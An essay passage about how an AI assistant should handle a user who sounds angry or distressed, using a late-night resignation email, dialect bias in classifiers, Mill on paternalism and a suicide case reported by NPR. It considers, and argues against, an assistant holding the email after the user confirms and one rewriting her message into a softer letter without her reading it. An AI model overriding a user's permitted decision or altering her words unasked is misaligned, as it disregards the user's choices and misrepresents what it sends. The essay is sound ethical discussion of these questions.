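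The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when a hearer gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice about who they are. A classifier may not be prejudiced in the ordinary sense, but if it labels a dialect many Black users speak as angry, and the assistant doubts people labeled angry, the assistant could give Black users' word less credit for much the same reason.

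Another objection is that holding the email is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's choice for her own good. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill allows a bystander to seize the man if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide. An assistant nearly always has time to give a warning. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgments with its own, however good its intentions.

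This objection is much weaker when the user has asked to be stopped. Someone who turned on Mail Goggles chose the obstacle in advance. In May 2026, OpenAI added a similar optional feature for crises to ChatGPT, called Trusted Contact, which is meant to connect people who are struggling with someone they trust. But NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

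People may also feel pressure to sound calm in order to get help. One user on OpenAI's forum wrote that they could talk to ChatGPT "in a robotic manner" but found it unnatural. Another, who described years of trauma and loneliness, said ChatGPT had twice saved their life, but that they could no longer show any emotion without it switching to crisis-line numbers they had already tried. ChatGPT may well have been right to detect distress, but the user seems to have learned to hide it, which makes the distress harder to detect and the user harder to help. People whose ordinary writing is mistaken for anger by a classifier would face the same pressure, and would have to change more of how they naturally write to avoid being misread.

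### The case for responding to distress

The reply to these objections is that choosing to ignore visible distress can also harm people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know how serious her condition was, but she had confided in ChatGPT for months. An assistant that disregarded users' moods would have ignored the only available warning.

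ChatGPT did recommend a crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. Suicide-prevention specialists told NPR that people at risk need to reach a trained human and that a suggestion may not be enough. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is over 1.3 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users.

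This is a strong argument for noticing and responding to distress, but a weaker one for overriding what someone has asked for, which is the main target of the objections from credibility and paternalism. An assistant can express concern, give accurate information or suggest a person to call without claiming to know the user's mind better than she does. The two sides conflict directly when the only way to prevent the harm is to act against the person's wishes. If the harm is death, a fairly uncertain inference may justify doing so, even though it will sometimes send help to someone who doesn't need it. A rash resignation can do serious harm, but people do recover from it, and leaving a job is an adult's right.

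The table applies this to two of the users who might have sent the angry message.

| Response at 1:40 a.m. | She signed with a new employer last week | She had no thought of leaving an hour ago |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email at once | She gets what she wanted | She regrets it at breakfast, and her employer may refuse to take it back |
| "You seem upset. Are you sure?" | She has to defend her mood as well as her decision | She may stop, or may get angrier and say yes |
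| "Your employer may not let you withdraw this. Send it now or at 9 a.m.?" | She answers "now" and loses a few seconds | She has a reason to wait and an easy way to do it |
| Hold it until morning even after she says yes | It overrules a decision she was entitled to make, and she may miss a notice deadline | She is spared the regret, but only because the assistant refused to believe her |

The third response answers most of the objections. It doesn't mention her state of mind, so it can't insult her by getting it wrong, and she doesn't have to sound calm to get the email sent. It also answers much of the reply, because a user acting on impulse gets a warning before the step she can't undo. Some people will still choose "now" and regret it, and an assistant that respects their choice has to accept that.

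If the assistant asks the question only of people who sound angry, speakers of African American English could face it about twice as often as others for the same considered resignation. Asking everyone who resigns is fairer, because a person's dialect or blunt style then doesn't affect whether they are asked.

Softening the email would be a different mistake. If an assistant tried to protect the angry user by turning her message into a warm letter of thanks, she might approve it at 1:40 without reading it closely. By morning, even if she still wanted to resign, she could have the same complaint as the people who told Claude "it wasn't me".

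The balance changes if she writes, "Send my resignation. I won't be needing a job any more." She may have won the lottery, or she may be thinking of ending her life. Here the assistant should ask what she means before it deals with the email, even though the question may be unnecessary and she may find it intrusive. A wrong guess would then lead to one odd question rather than a visit from the police.
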